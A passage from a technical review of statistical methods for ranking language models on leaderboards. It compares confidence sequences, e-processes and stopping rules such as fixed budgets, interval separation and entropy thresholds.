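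Khosravi and Huo's rank confidence sequences solve a different problem, in which all models answer the same test questions. The method lists every possible ordering of the models, including ties, and eliminates an ordering once the evidence against it is strong enough. It reports only statements that are true in every remaining ordering. Three models have 13 orderings and eight have 545,835, so larger sets of models need a shortcut. In the simulation with 200 looks, the method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs. It does not cover pairwise matches or adaptively chosen questions, but it lets the evaluator drop a model permanently at any time.

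*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies benchmarks that evaluators run several times because the models' answers vary. On one set of mathematics questions, 9 of 20 single runs ranked ten models differently from the average of all 20 runs. The paper's method established the order of 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs. Every model must answer every question in each run, so the method does not choose pairs adaptively.

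These methods differ in what they allow:

| Method | Data | Adaptive pairing | Stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-Rank (Sargent and colleagues) | votes between two models | yes, with recorded probabilities | no |
| SERPANT (Gu and colleagues) | votes between two models | yes | yes |
| Rank confidence sequences (Khosravi and Huo) | shared test questions | no | yes |
| Gao and colleagues | repeated runs of a benchmark | no | yes |

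ResponseGraphUCB with its strict intervals also allows both, while *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) allows neither. Its method can handle uneven sampling of pairings, but the sampling probabilities must not change in response to results.

Confidence intervals that remain valid under adaptive choice do not guarantee that adaptive choice is efficient. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) compared rules for choosing the next question while keeping anytime-valid intervals, and found that uniform sampling sometimes did better than the adaptive rules.

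### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. A school that submits 100 pieces of work to the No More Marking platform makes 1,000 comparisons, so each piece appears in 20, whether the pieces are close in quality or far apart. The evaluator knows in advance how many comparisons will be needed and can compute intervals once at the end. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed sample is too large for some purposes and too small for others. According to Khosravi and Huo, the alternative proposed in that paper allows early stopping at a few looks scheduled in advance, with a stricter test at each look. It does not correct for testing many pairs of models.

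A second rule stops when the confidence intervals separate the agents. Closer agents then need more matches, and the error limit holds if the intervals are anytime-valid. The saving is largest when the evaluator stops each agent separately. In one simulation, Khosravi and Huo tried to identify the top three models. Dropping each model once its own status was clear used 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all models continued until the last one was settled. On real results for 395 language models, the same approach used 6.2%, because most models were far from the top three.

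Like ResponseGraphUCB, this rule may never separate two equal agents. With a 5% error limit, an anytime-valid test will run forever on two equal agents at least 95% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs to set a maximum number of matches or a margin below which differences do not matter. Establishing that a win rate is within two percentage points of 50% takes about 2,400 matches with an ordinary 95% interval, and more with an anytime-valid one.

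A third rule stops when the entropy of the probability distribution over rankings falls below a threshold. It suits an evaluator who already uses expected information gain, and it can combine evidence from all pairings. However, an entropy threshold does not correspond to a fixed chance of error. Suppose the most likely ranking has a probability of 95%, so the chance of error is 5%. The entropy is 0.29 bits if a single alternative has the rest of the probability, and 0.62 bits if 100 alternatives share it equally. Stopping when the most likely ranking reaches a chosen probability is easier to interpret.

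Either version can stop on an arbitrary order when two agents are equal. After many matches, there is about a 10% chance at any one check that the posterior gives one of them at least a 95% probability of being better. If the evaluator keeps checking, the chance that this happens at least once approaches certainty. The posterior is still correct on average over agents drawn from the prior, but a continuous prior gives exact ties zero probability. In the 60% cycle with the uneven schedule, a Bradley-Terry posterior would also reach any entropy threshold while ranking A first.

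School assessors have considered stopping when scale separation reliability (SSR) is high enough, but adaptive pairing can make SSR reach its target too early. Jayasinghe and colleagues propose Posterior Separation Reliability, a version of SSR computed from the posterior, which rose with accuracy in their simulations. Like SSR, it can be high while the order of the top two agents is still unclear.
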